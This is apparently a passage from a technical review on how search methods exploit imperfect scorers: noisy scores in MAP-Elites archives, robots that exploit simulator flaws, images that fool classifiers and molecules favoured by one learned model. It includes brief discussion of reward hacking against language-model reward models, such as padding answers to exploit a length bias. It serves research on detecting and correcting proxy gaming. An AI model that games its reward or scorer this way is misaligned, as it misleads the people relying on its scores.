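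GRPO and evolution strategies also receive noisy scores, but each update combines many scores and then discards them. A lucky score reinforces an answer more than it should in one step, but the next step scores new answers, which don't have to beat the old score. The bias returns if developers save many versions of a model during training and release the one that scores highest on a noisy test.

### Re-testing what the archive kept

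In *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, Flageat and Cully measured the effect on four simulated robot tasks. For a jointed arm and a six-legged robot, whose controllers couldn't react to what was happening, they added the same random error to every solution's measured score and descriptor. In the other two tasks, Walker and Ant, a neural network controlled a walking robot. The randomness came from the robot's starting position and joint speeds, so some controllers coped with it better than others.

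They compared seven algorithms at budgets of 256 to 16,384 evaluations per generation, with 10 runs per setting and 1,120 in all. Re-tests during the search counted towards the budget. With 1,024 evaluations, plain MAP-Elites could test 1,024 new solutions once each, whereas a method that tested each solution eight times could try only 128.

After each run, the researchers built the corrected archive by sorting the re-tested solutions into an empty archive by their median scores and descriptors. They tried up to 16,384 re-tests per solution but settled on 512, because the error hardly fell beyond that. A corrected archive can have fewer filled cells than the original, because two solutions from different cells may turn out to belong in the same cell, which keeps only the better one.

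Their measure of error starts from the QD-score, which is the sum of all the elites' scores:

QD-score loss = (recorded QD-score − corrected QD-score) / recorded QD-score

If the recorded scores add up to 1,000 and the corrected ones to 700, the loss is 30%. The loss includes both exaggerated scores and cells that the search never really filled.

Plain MAP-Elites consistently had the worst loss. Even a baseline that filled the same kind of archive with new random solutions, instead of altered elites, estimated its solutions' quality significantly better on every task except Ant. Flageat and Cully explain that MAP-Elites keeps testing similar solutions until one gets a lucky score. Random solutions differ more in true quality, so more of the difference between their scores is real. On Walker, the random baseline also had a higher corrected QD-score than MAP-Elites, which means it produced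 a better archive.

MAP-Elites also favours solutions whose behaviour varies. A robot that moves differently in each test lands in different cells, which gives it and its near-copies more chances to enter the archive. Two methods that regularly re-tested their archives kept significantly more repeatable solutions than MAP-Elites on both Walker and Ant.

Solutions with more variable scores have a similar advantage. A solution with a true value of 0 and noise with a standard deviation of 1 beats a stored score of 2.5 in about 0.6% of tests, while one with a true value of −1 and a standard deviation of 2 beats it in about 4%. An archive that tests each new solution once is therefore more likely to accept the worse, less reliable one.

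### How large the errors are

In *Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Tjanaka, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) ran several algorithms on four simulated walking tasks, with a million evaluations per run and one test per solution. They then re-tested each archived solution 10 times, compared its mean score with its stored score, and reported the errors in the same units as the score.

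The table shows two of the algorithms. PGA-MAP-Elites uses the same kind of archive as plain MAP-Elites but makes half of its new solutions with gradient steps. The average stored scores are calculated from the paper's totals, and the percentages show how much of each average was lost on re-testing.

| Task | MAP-Elites: average stored score | MAP-Elites: average overstatement | PGA-MAP-Elites: average stored score | PGA-MAP-Elites: average overstatement |
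|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 740 | 109 (15%) | 970 | 4 (0.4%) |
| Half-Cheetah | 1,280 | 339 (26%) | 1,850 | 92 (5%) |
| Hopper | 1,470 | 509 (35%) | 1,720 | 435 (25%) |
| Walker | 370 | 186 (50%) | 1,390 | 74 (5%) |

The error can be worse for the solution people are most likely to choose. The best one-legged hopper from plain MAP-Elites had a stored score of 2,648, above the benchmark's threshold of 2,500 for having learned to walk. When Tjanaka and colleagues watched it, it hopped forward a few steps and fell over.

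Noise can affect descriptors as well as scores. Flageat and Cully (2020), in *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids*, added noise to both on three tasks, using archives of about 10,000 cells. Re-testing showed that fewer than 20% of the elites kept by plain MAP-Elites belonged in their cells. A user who wanted a robot with a particular way of walking would usually have got one that walks differently.

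### Gradients reduced the error

Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022) investigated the gap between plain MAP-Elites and PGA-MAP-Elites in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*. They used the same four walking tasks, with 20 runs of each algorithm and 50 re-tests of each solution. Plain MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score loss on every task except Hopper, where the two were similar. After re-testing, the highest score in the PGA-MAP-Elites archive fell by less than 20% on every task, and by less than 5% on Half-Cheetah and Ant.

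They also varied the proportion of new solutions made by gradient steps. Plain MAP-Elites, which uses none, lost the most on re-testing. The version that used only gradient steps lost about as little as the mixtures, but its archives were worse overall and its results varied more between runs.

This comparison is cleaner than most because the archive and the single score stay the same and only the way of making new solutions changes. Searching without gradients did not protect against random error here, and adding gradients reduced that error, probably because the gradient comes from a critic, a network that learns from many past trials to predict future reward. Its direction therefore doesn't depend on one lucky test. The critic can also overestimate, so the underlying algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower prediction when it updates them.

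MAP-Elites-ES, which improves archived solutions with evolution strategies, had the lowest QD-score losses in that study, probably in large part because it tested each candidate 30 times before adding it to the archive. When Tjanaka and colleagues ran a version that tested candidates only once, its stored scores overstated the average solution's performance by 645 on Half-Cheetah and 631 on Hopper, more than plain MAP-Elites did. On Ant, however, its solutions did better than their stored scores.

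### The remedies and their costs

#### Testing every newcomer repeatedly

The simplest remedy is to test each new candidate several times and average the scores. With 32 tests, the standard deviation of the error falls by a factor of √32, or about 5.7. In the worked example, that would cut the overstatement from 2.5 to about 0.44, but the search would need 32 times as many tests. With the original number of tests, each cell would receive about three candidates instead of 100.

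Flageat and Cully included a version of MAP-Elites that tested each new solution 32 times. With 256 evaluations per generation, it could try only eight solutions at each step, and plain MAP-Elites outperformed it. They suspect that heavy testing also hinders exploration. A robot that has only begun to walk will often fall, so its average score is poor and the archive rejects it. But such a robot may be a necessary step towards one that walks reliably, and with a single test it has some chance of entering the archive and becoming a parent.

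Better score estimates can make results worse if the descriptor stays wrong. Flageat and Cully's 2020 experiments included a method that gave elites extra tests but never moved them to another cell. It did worse than plain MAP-Elites because solutions that really were good occupied the wrong cells, and new solutions couldn't replace them even when noise inflated the new solutions' scores.

#### Re-testing the archive

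Archive-sampling, one of the new methods in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, tests each new solution once and uses its extra tests on solutions already in the archive. In each generation, it empties the archive, tests every solution once more, and puts the solutions back according to their running averages, so any solution that got in by luck is soon retested. Each cell also holds a second solution in case the first one moves or drops out.

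Larger archives need more re-tests. With 1,024 cells and two solutions per cell, a full archive needs 2,048 re-tests before the search can try anything new. A new solution with one lucky score can also displace one that has been tested many times. Parallel-Adaptive-sampling, a variant, fixes this by testing new solutions as often as the median archived solution, which slows the search as the run goes on. Flageat and Cully found that these two methods clearly beat all the others on Ant, the hardest task, when the budget was large enough to run them.

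#### Deep-Grid

Deep-Grid tests each solution only once. Each cell holds many solutions, 50 in the original version. Every newcomer enters the cell that matches its descriptor, and if the cell is full, it replaces a random occupant regardless of either one's score. To choose a parent, the algorithm picks a random cell and then favours the higher-scoring solutions in it.

A lucky score therefore can't protect a solution for long. In a full cell of 50, each newcomer has a 2% chance of removing any given occupant, so only about 13% of occupants survive 100 newcomers. Good solutions last through their offspring, because slightly altered copies of a solution that belongs in its cell tend to land there, while copies of a misplaced solution tend to land elsewhere. In the 2020 experiments, Deep-Grid got only about 20% of its cells wrong.

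Deep-Grid also throws away its best solutions at random, so it struggles to converge on the highest scores. It was the best method on three of the four tasks in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* but not on Ant. In the 2022 study by Flageat and colleagues, which used networks with about 20,000 weights, its losses were close to those of plain MAP-Elites. The researchers suggest that with so many weights, solutions in the same cell may have too little in common for one's score to be good evidence of another's quality.

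Accurate scores alone don't make a good archive. Flageat and Cully also combined Deep-Grid with eight tests of each new solution. The combination had the lowest QD-score loss of all the methods, but its corrected QD-score was lower than ordinary Deep-Grid's on the six-legged robot and Ant, probably because it explored less.

#### Extract-QD

In *Extract-QD Framework*, Flageat, Huber and colleagues (2025) reserve a fixed share of evaluations for re-testing archived solutions. Their main algorithm, Extract-MAP-Elites, uses a quarter of each generation's evaluations this way, so out of 128, 96 go to new solutions and 32 to archived ones. The algorithm removes the chosen solutions from the archive, combines their new results with their earlier ones, and has them compete for a cell again. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, and the highest-ranked are the most likely to be re-tested. This is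 sensible because lucky scores are concentrated among them.

The number of re-tests per generation no longer grows with the archive, although each solution in a large archive waits longer for its next test. With 1,024 evaluations per generation, Extract-MAP-Elites beat all the existing methods on Ant and matched the best of them on every other task. Flageat and colleagues then added the same procedure to PGA-MAP-Elites. With the same total number of evaluations, the corrected QD-score improved on all three tasks they tried. Using a quarter of the evaluations for re-tests was therefore worthwhile, even though it left fewer for new solutions. Flageat and colleagues focused on estimating quality correctly and left the preference for repeatable solutions to later work.

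### Lucky points on a Pareto front

Multi-objective search has the same problem. *Adaptive Resampling with Bootstrap for Noisy Multi-Objective Optimization Problems* (2025) explains that an overestimated score can give a solution the wrong rank in NSGA-II, and that without re-sampling the solution may stay on the front permanently. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) states that noise easily puts the wrong solutions into an archive of non-dominated solutions.

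*Quantum Control Experiments as a Testbed for Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms* (2011) reports an experiment in which researchers ran a multi-objective algorithm on a noisy simulation and then re-evaluated the solutions on the resulting front. Repeated tests of a single solution formed an elliptical cloud of points, and the points on the front were the luckiest outliers of such clouds. At higher noise levels, the measured fronts still looked reasonable compared with the best known noise-free front, but re-evaluating the same solutions did not reproduce the measured fronts.

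With more objectives, a solution has more chances to be kept because of a lucky score. If 100 solutions were equally good on all five objectives and each score had independent noise, about 44 would look non-dominated by Ilienko and Jin's formula. A decision maker would see 44 apparently different trade-offs, but none of the differences would be real. SMS-EMOA's rule for two objectives adds to the problem because it always keeps the solution with the best score on each objective, however lucky that score was.

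The remedies are similar too. Some versions of NSGA-II test every solution a fixed number of times. Others vary the number during the run, for instance according to each solution's rank or the uncertainty of its scores.

### Errors that survive every re-test

All of these remedies rely on errors that change from one test to the next. A measured score can be written as

measured score = true value + systematic error + random error

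Averaging many tests reduces only random error, so an archive corrected this way still contains systematic error, such as a reward model's bias towards long answers.

Re-testing can even make a hack that exploits such a bias less likely to be removed. Suppose padding always adds 2 points to an answer's score, and the random error has a standard deviation of 1. If a padded answer and an equally good honest one are each tested once, the honest one wins about 8% of the time. With 512 tests each, the honest one almost never wins. Favouring repeatable behaviour doesn't help either if the exploit works every time.

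Keeping the test fixed can turn random error into systematic error. *EvoPref* (2026) describes a multi-objective evolutionary method for tuning language models. It scores all the models in a generation on the same 256 prompts, so that none of them gets an easier set. To reduce noise, it also measures honesty on the same 100 questions throughout the search. If a model would get half of all such questions right, its score on a random 100 would have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Among 100 equally honest models with independent results, the highest score would be about 12.5 points too high. The real error is probably smaller, since related models tend to fail on the same questions. Retesting on those 100 questions would barely reduce it, but testing on new ones would. *Evolutionary Soups* scores its candidates on fresh data.

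New questions don't help if the scorer misjudges all of them in the same way, as a learned scorer can. The robot experiments here have the same limit because they re-tested solutions in the simulator that had guided the search. A controller that reliably exploited a flaw in the simulated physics would have kept its full score.

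## Experiments with simulators: robots evolved in an imperfect model

A trial on the real robot can expose an exploit that every re-test in the simulator would miss. The simulated score is a proxy for the true value, which is the score on the real robot, and researchers can measure both. The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) defines the reality gap as the difference between a simulated and a real environment in dynamics, sensing, actuation and system design.

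Evolutionary roboticists accept this gap because testing thousands of controllers on physical robots is impractical. *The value of information and the emergence of communication* (2026) notes the risk that evolution will exploit flaws that exist only in the simulator. A method's value therefore depends on how well it uses the few real trials its designers can run.

### How often success in simulation is false

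Huber, Hélénon and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization for Sim2real Transfer of Automatically Generated Grasping Datasets*, measured how often grasping movements found by quality-diversity search fail on real robots. They used three quality-diversity algorithms to generate movements for three robots and 32 everyday objects, then ran 7,183 of the movements on the robots. All of these had succeeded in the simulator, but only 34% succeeded in reality, so about two-thirds of the tested grasps count as hacked by the definition used earlier.

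Many of the failures were exploits. Some grasps pushed the gripper into a part of the object where no real gripper could go. Others pressed on one side of an object to lift it and caught it in the air, which worked only because the simulator had the object's mass distribution wrong. Some grasps for a padlock closed on a part that existed only in the 3D model. Other grasps were fragile. They would fail after the slightest disturbance, but they counted as successes because the simulator behaved identically every time.

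Diversity did not filter these grasps out. Two of the algorithms looked only for different ways to succeed, and 31% and 33% of their grasps worked on the robots. The third, a variant of MAP-Elites that also optimised the grasp's stability, reached 41%. The experiment doesn't show whether an archive collects more exploits or fewer, because it had no single-solution search for comparison. But Huber and colleagues say that quality-diversity search is good at finding solutions that exploit a simulator's weaknesses, and they suggest using it to find out what needs fixing in the simulator.

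### The transferability approach

Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2012), in *The Transferability Approach*, proposed that efficiency in simulation often conflicts with transfer to the robot, because the highest-scoring controllers exploit badly modelled physics. They therefore made the expected agreement between simulator and robot an objective in its own right. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013), which uses the approach as part of a method for evolving many gaits at once, describes how it works:

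1. A population of controllers evolves in simulation, with a score for the task, such as forward speed.
2. During the search, the researchers run a few candidates on the physical robot and measure how far each one's real behaviour differs from its simulated behaviour.
3. A regression model learns from these trials to predict the agreement for any candidate from a description of it.
4. A multi-objective algorithm selects for both the task score and the predicted agreement.

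Koos and colleagues tested the approach on a small wheeled robot that had to navigate and a four-legged robot that had to walk, and needed about ten physical trials for each. *Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* reports that a robot using a controller found this way walked 1.19 metres in simulation and 1.09 in reality, about 8% less.

Agreement would be a poor objective on its own, because a robot that stands still behaves the same way in simulation and in reality. Suppose a search finds three gaits. The first covers 1.6 metres in simulation with an agreement of 0.2, the second covers 1.2 metres with an agreement of 0.9, and the third barely moves but has an agreement of 1. None dominates another, so all three stay on the front, including the first, which is probably an exploit. The method doesn't remove the exploit, but the low agreement score shows that the gait may fail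 on a real robot, and the second gait is still available.

The new information in this design comes from the real trials. A single-objective search could use the same regression model by subtracting a penalty for low predicted agreement from its score. With two separate scores, designers don't have to set the size of the penalty in advance, which helps when they don't yet know how much simulated speed they must give up. This makes it easier to choose between solutions, but a penalised search with the right weight might have found an equally good gait.

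The regression model is also a proxy, and with about ten examples it is probably a rough one. The search will tend to favour controllers whose agreement the model overestimates. Running some of the favoured candidates on the robot during the search can catch this error before the search ends.

### Searching an archive on a damaged robot

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *Robots that can adapt like animals*, ran the real trials only after the evolutionary search was over. Their main robot had six legs and 18 motors, and 36 numbers set its gait. The descriptor was the proportion of time that each leg touched the ground, rounded to one of five levels, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. MAP-Elites ran 40 million simulated trials of the undamaged robot and filled about 13,000 of the cells, each with the fastest gait it found for that pattern of leg use.

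Building one archive took about two weeks on a 16-core computer. A trial on the physical robot took about 8 seconds, so 40 million of them would have taken ten years without a break.

The researchers then damaged the robot, which made the simulator wrong in a way nobody had modelled. Without a diagnosis of the damage, the robot used the speeds in the archive as uncertain predictions, tried the most promising gait, measured the result and corrected its predictions before choosing again. The search stopped once a tested gait reached at least 90% of the highest speed still predicted for any gait.

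#### What one trial changes

After the first trial, leaving out a very small allowance for measurement noise, the correction is

new prediction for gait x = simulated speed of x + k × (measured speed − simulated speed of the tested gait)

where k depends on how similar x is to the tested gait. It is 1 for the tested gait itself and falls towards 0 as the pattern of leg use becomes more different. With the researchers' settings, k is about 0.75 for a gait in which one leg's contact time differs by a quarter of the full range, and about 0.06 if it differs by the whole range.

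Suppose the archive predicts 0.40 metres per second for a gait, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. The predicted speed of a similar gait then drops from 0.38 to about 0.15, while that of a gait that uses a leg completely differently drops only to 0.36. One failed trial can therefore rule out many gaits that rely on a broken leg while barely changing the predictions for the rest of the archive.

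#### Results on the physical robot

Cully and colleagues tested a robot undamaged, with four kinds of damage, and with a makeshift repair. In each condition, they ran the search five times with each of eight separately evolved archives, for a total of 240 runs. When damaged, the robot typically needed 8 trials and 66 seconds to find a working gait. Its median speed ranged from 0.17 to 0.24 metres per second across the four kinds of damage. With a standard hand-designed gait, the robot walked at 0.24 metres per second when intact but only 0.03 to 0.05 after damage.

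The undamaged robot shows the ordinary reality gap, since the gait with the highest simulated score was usually more than 10% slower in reality. The search would have stopped after one trial if that gait had reached 90% of its predicted speed, but it typically took three. After those trials, the robot walked at 0.32 metres per second, a third faster than the hand-designed gait.

The method can only find what the archive contains. Cully and colleagues also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of damage, using archives of about 11,000 postures. The arm reached its target in every run for 12 kinds of damage, but in only 60% and 80% of runs for the other two, because the archives didn't contain the postures that would have worked.

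#### Which part did the work

The researchers compared their method with versions that lacked one or more of its parts. Physical tests would have taken months and worn out the robot, so they simulated robots with one leg missing and added noise to the speed measurements. They ran each method 480 times. Bayesian optimisation, which appears in the table, fits a statistical model to the trials so far and uses it to choose the next one.

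| Method | Median speed after 17 trials (m/s) | Median speed after 150 trials (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method: archive, simulated speeds and Bayesian optimisation | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Archive, gaits tried at random | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Archive, Bayesian optimisation without the simulated speeds | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Archive, policy gradient | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| No archive, Bayesian optimisation | 0.04 | 0.08 |
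| No archive, policy gradient | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Trying gaits at random from the archive and keeping the fastest gave about four-fifths of the full method's speed. Most of the speed therefore came from the archive and the simple rule of keeping whatever passed the test, and less came from how the method chose which gaits to try.

The bottom row, where the policy gradient method did far worse, is not a fair comparison of gradient learning with evolution. This method needed 15 trials to estimate a single gradient, so 17 trials allowed only one step. It also started from random gaits, whereas the archive had already benefited from 40 million simulated trials. A fairer comparison would use a policy trained with gradient methods in the same simulator before the damage.

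In both this method and the transferability approach, the population provided alternatives and real trials showed which ones to trust. The archive's own scores would have been a poor guide to the damaged robot. In Cully and colleagues' example, the archive initially predicted large areas of fast gaits for a robot with a missing leg, and most of those areas disappeared during the trials.

### Checks that are themselves imperfect

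Even in trials on a real robot, the measurement can be wrong. Cully and colleagues' robot estimated its own speed with a camera. When damage made the robot flip over, the software sometimes calculated that it had travelled several metres forwards. Without a correction, the search would have chosen falling over as a high-scoring gait. The researchers set every distance above two metres or below zero to zero. This kind of cap works when designers know roughly what a realistic score is.

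Short trials can also mislead. Kim (2026), in *Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage*, studied a simulated six-legged robot that tried gaits in bursts of 0.75 seconds, some extended to 1.5 seconds. Kim did not reset the robot between trials, so a bad trial could leave it in a worse position for the next one. Kim then measured the chosen gait in a separate 3-second test and scored its quality from 0 to 1.

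Kim compared a cautious method with a baseline inspired by Cully and colleagues' method on 108 damage tasks. Both chose from the same 24 gaits and had up to ten trials. The baseline favored gaits whose performance was uncertain, since these might turn out to be very good. The cautious method penalized uncertainty and also had predictions of how each gait would hold up over repeated use on a damaged robot. Its final gaits scored 0.106 higher on average, and very poor final gaits were 27.8 percentage points less common.

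The cautious method beat a robot that kept its default gait by a smaller margin, 0.086, so the baseline did slightly worse than no adaptation, despite its ten trials. This doesn't overturn the earlier results, because Kim's baseline isn't an exact copy of the original method and had 24 gaits to choose from instead of 13,000. But it shows that testing candidates doesn't guarantee a better choice if the tests are short and have side effects. In a separate development test, removing the penalty for uncertainty lowered the final quality by 0.068. The evidence that the long-term predictions helped was inconclusive.

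### Gradient training on randomised simulators

Gradient methods have their own way of dealing with the reality gap. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) describes PPO as the de facto approach for transferring policies from simulation to robots, and combines it with domain randomisation. The policy trains in many simulated environments at once and has to do well across all of them. Each environment has different values for quantities such as the robot's mass, the length of its parts, and the friction and slope of the ground.

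Randomisation can lower an exploit's average score. A gait that works only because simulated friction is too high scores well in high-friction environments and poorly in others. Randomisation turns some of the simulator's systematic error into random error, which averaging reduces (see the earlier section on noise). This works only for the quantities that the designers vary, and only if the range they choose covers the real value.

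Randomising the simulator has had mixed results. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026), a survey, describes a 2018 experiment in which a robot trained with randomised mass, friction, damping and delays pushed real objects without further training. In another experiment from the same year, randomising the dynamics was not enough for a four-legged robot. The researchers first had to build a better model of its motors, and then randomised only what they were still unsure about.

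Real data helps gradient methods too. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, finds that policies trained with a fixed range of randomisation usually perform worse on the real system than policies whose training adapts the range. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes one such adaptive method, SimOpt, which adjusts the simulator until its trajectories match real ones. SimOpt needs no score from the real robot because it uses real trials to correct the simulator rather than to choose between candidates.

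Methods that don't use evolution can also keep alternatives and test them later. Exarchos, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Transfer via Kinematic Domain Randomization and Adaptation*, used reinforcement learning to train several policies that each took a description of the robot's body as an input. They then used Bayesian optimisation to find the combination of policy and description that worked best in a few trials in the target environment. This is close to Cully and colleagues' design, with gradient-trained policies in place of the archive, although the target environments were also simulated.

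A single gradient-trained policy can also offer a range of trade-offs. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) used a version of PPO to train one policy that takes the weights of seven rewards as an input, choosing the weights at random during training. Engineers can then change the weights after training and see the new behaviour immediately. This helps with transfer because, according to Alegre and colleagues, smooth movement usually needs a much higher weight on real hardware than in simulation. They tuned the weights by hand to transfer dynamic movements to a robot, doing the checking that Cully and colleagues' algorithm did automatically.

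*SimEX* (2026) develops robot skills in simulation, then repairs them using feedback from five physical trials per task, about ten minutes of robot time. On three tasks, including towel folding and barcode scanning, it succeeded in 26 of 30 attempts, compared with 2 of 30 for direct transfer from simulation. No other method succeeded more than 3 times, although the adaptive ones also had five trials, so the benefit of a few trials depends partly on how a method uses them.

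No published study appears to directly compare an evolved archive with gradient training on randomised simulators. A fair comparison would give both methods the same simulator, computing time and number of real trials. Without one, the robot experiments support keeping alternatives and testing them in the real world, but they don't show that evolution produces those alternatives better than gradients do.

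### When nobody can afford a real trial

If each grasp in an archive independently has a 34% chance of working, the rate that Huber and colleagues measured, a robot that can try ten grasps has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.66¹⁰) of finding one that works. A robot that has to commit to one grasp without testing any still has a 34% chance, however large the archive is. In practice, grasps also share the simulator's errors, so ten grasps for the same badly modelled object may all fail.

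*AutoQD* (2025), which describes a quality-diversity method for walking robots, makes a similar point about changes to a robot's mass. According to the paper, many policies in a diverse population will probably perform poorly after a substantial change. The goal is only for some of them to adapt well, and someone then has to find out which ones do.

A second simulated test can partly replace the missing check. Huber and colleagues re-simulated each grasp 100 times with small random changes to the object's position, the robot's joints and the friction, and recorded how often it still worked. On one of their robots, 44% of the original grasps had succeeded in reality, compared with 60% of those that ranked in the top five for robustness. They then ran MAP-Elites again with robustness as the score, and the best grasps from that run succeeded 84% of the time.

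The improvement from 44% to 60% came from choosing better within existing archives, so an archive can be useful even without real trials during the search. The further rise to 84% came from optimising a better proxy. The experiment didn't include a single-solution search, which might have benefited just as much from the new score. The method also used some real data, because the researchers based the size of the random changes to position and joints on errors they had measured on real equipment.

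Robustness in simulation still only weakly predicted whether a particular grasp would work in reality. Its correlation with real success averaged 0.27, and even the five least robust grasps succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 44% for the original set. Huber and colleagues would have liked to randomise the objects' mass distribution as well, but they consider how to do this realistically an open problem. Some errors are even harder to remove by randomising. For example, one part of the padlock exists only in the 3D model, and a grasp on that part can survive any change in friction because all 100 simulations include it.

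## Experiments with learned scorers: images, molecules and offline design

Testing every candidate in a laboratory, or showing each one to a person, usually costs too much, so designers often train a model on past results and search for candidates it predicts will do well. Such a learned scorer tends to be accurate near its training data but can be badly wrong elsewhere. Scoring a candidate again with the same model repeats any error. The reward models used to train language models are also learned scorers, but images, molecules and engineering designs are easier to check against a more accurate measure than language-model outputs are.

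### Images that fool a classifier

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used MAP-Elites to search for images that a classifier would label with high confidence, hoping to get recognisable pictures. Their archive had one cell for each class, such as starfish or baseball, and each cell held the image with the highest confidence for that class. A new image replaced the existing one in every cell where it scored higher, so one image could fill several cells.

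They ran the search against a classifier of handwritten digits and against one trained to recognise 1,000 classes using ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. They encoded images in two ways. The direct encoding starts from random noise and mutates pixels separately. The indirect encoding evolves a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetrical and repeating patterns.

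| Search | Classifier | Length of run | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution, direct encoding | Digits | 200 generations | 99.99% |
| Evolution, indirect encoding | Digits | 200 generations | 99.99% |
| Evolution, direct encoding | ImageNet | 20,000 generations | 21.59% |
| Evolution, indirect encoding | ImageNet | 5,000 generations | 88.11% |
| Gradient ascent on pixels | ImageNet | Until it reached 99.99% | 99.99% |

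The ImageNet classifier's median confidence was 60.3% on real photographs and 86.7% on those it labelled correctly. The indirectly encoded images therefore scored about as well as real photographs, but people could not tell what most of them were meant to be. Some made sense to a viewer who knew the label, such as the baseball image, which had red stitching on a white background.

The directly encoded search did much worse against the ImageNet classifier, although it still found images for 45 classes with at least 99% confidence. Its median confidence was low because the search had made less progress on the proxy. The images were no more recognisable, so the low median is not a sign of resistance to hacking.

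Gradient ascent computes how each pixel affects the classifier's confidence and changes the pixels to raise it. It produced a third kind of image, also mostly unrecognisable. When the researchers moved the image slightly towards the average photograph at every step, the results became more recognisable and the mean confidence fell only to 98.6%. We can infer little about GRPO from this comparison, because GRPO never differentiates its reward model. The comparison is also unequal, because the researchers stopped gradient ascent at a chosen confidence and evolution after a chosen number of generations.

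#### Many cells, many hacks

Nguyen and colleagues were surprised by how diverse the archive was. Separate runs found different images for the same class, so they conclude that there are many ways to fool the same network. Within a run, exploits also spread between cells. One type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

An archive like this would do very well on the usual measures, because most cells were full and most held high scores, even though nearly all the high-scoring images were hacks. Part of the problem is that the classifier supplied both the scores and the cells. An image counted as a starfish only because the classifier labelled it one, so the archive was diverse only according to the classifier's labels. Measuring the descriptor independently would have made the labels trustworthy, but each cell would still have selected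 for the flawed score.

The scorer explains most of the gap between confidence and recognisability here. According to Nguyen and colleagues, evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results as MAP-Elites, so keeping an archive neither caused the hacking nor reduced it. The indirect encoding doesn't explain the gap either, because people on the website Picbreeder had used the same encoding to evolve recognisable objects by choosing images they liked, and the ImageNet classifier often labelled these sensibly. Replacing the human selectors with a classifier was enough to fill the archive with unrecognisable images.

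The researchers' leading explanation is that a classifier only has to separate its classes. The region it assigns to starfish can extend far beyond images that look like starfish, and an image deep inside that region gets high confidence. The evolved images only needed features that distinguish a class, and they often repeated the same feature many times. When the researchers deleted some of the repeated elements, confidence in many images fell a little.

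#### Second networks and retraining

A second classifier can reveal some of these hacks. Nguyen and colleagues trained two ImageNet networks that differed only in their random starting weights, evolved 1,000 images against each, and tested them on the other. The two networks agreed on the most likely label for 64% of the images, but both gave at least 99% confidence for only 6%, though many of the images had not reached 99% on the network they were evolved against either. Two networks with different architectures agreed on the label for only about 20% of the images.

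A second scorer is most informative when it is kept out of the search. Adding the extra networks to the score worked less well. When evolution selected for the average confidence of three different networks, that average still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes after 4,000 generations, with a median of 65%. Treating the three confidences as separate objectives could have been even more lenient, because an image that completely fooled one network could stay on the Pareto front even if the other two gave it low confidence.

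Retraining had mixed results. The researchers added fooling images to the training data as an extra class, trained a new network, and evolved new images against it. They repeated this with the digit classifier, and the median confidence for the new fooling images was above 97% for 13 of the 15 networks. With ImageNet, one round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder images in the extra class, so it had partly learned to reject a style of picture, even when the picture was recognisable.

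Later classifiers have the same problem. *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023) uses both gradient descent and an evolutionary algorithm to find images that fool CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a caption. The paper notes that gradient descent needs access to the model's internals, while evolution needs only its scores. Hiding a scorer's weights therefore prevents the gradient attack but not the evolutionary one. Raw images have too many dimensions for evolution alone, so the evolutionary attack searches the compressed space of an image generator.

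### Molecules that only one model likes

Drug designers use learned scorers to predict whether a molecule will act on a chosen protein. *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers* (Renz and colleagues, 2019) highlighted ways optimisers go wrong against such scorers that existing performance measures don't detect. *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto, 2022) describes the earlier paper's central experiment, repeats it and disputes its interpretation.

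For each of three proteins, Renz and colleagues split the known molecules into two halves with the same ratio of active to inactive molecules, then trained three random forests. A random forest is a large set of decision trees, and its score here is the share of trees that predict a molecule is active.

- The optimisation model learned from the first half, and the search tried to raise its score.
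- The model control learned from the same half with a different random seed.
- The data control learned from the second half.

The search never saw either control. If a molecule's high score reflected real activity, the controls should have given it a high score too.

The researchers tested three optimisers. The first was a genetic algorithm that mutates and recombines molecules. The second was a neural network that writes molecules as strings of text, which the researchers repeatedly fine-tuned on the best molecules it had just produced. The third was a particle swarm, in which many candidates move through a compressed space of molecules and share information about good regions. This is a rare case where a population method and a gradient-tuned generator were tested on the same learned scorer, although the fine-tuning trained the generator to imitate its own best outputs and did not use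 a policy-gradient method like PPO.

The optimisation score rose while the control scores levelled off far below it or, in some runs, fell. The genetic algorithm's population did not appear to protect against this. Renz and colleagues concluded that the optimisers were exploiting quirks of one model or of its half of the data, and suggested stopping a search once the control scores stop rising. This requires holding back a large part of the dataset, which makes the optimisation model worse when data are scarce.

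#### Was the optimiser to blame?

Langevin and colleagues tested whether the three models agreed about high-scoring molecules before any search had taken place. They held out a tenth of the data from training, added close chemical variants of those molecules, and scored the whole set with each model. The models disagreed badly. For the protein EGFR, the molecules with the highest optimisation scores, between 0.5 and 0.6, had data-control scores below 0.2.

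A low control score at the end of a search is therefore weak evidence against the optimiser. If ordinary molecules that score 0.55 on the first model typically score below 0.2 on the control, a designed molecule with those scores is no worse than an ordinary one. Langevin and colleagues used the set-aside molecules to calculate the range of control scores to expect from the optimisation scores reached at each stage of the search. The actual control scores never fell below that range.

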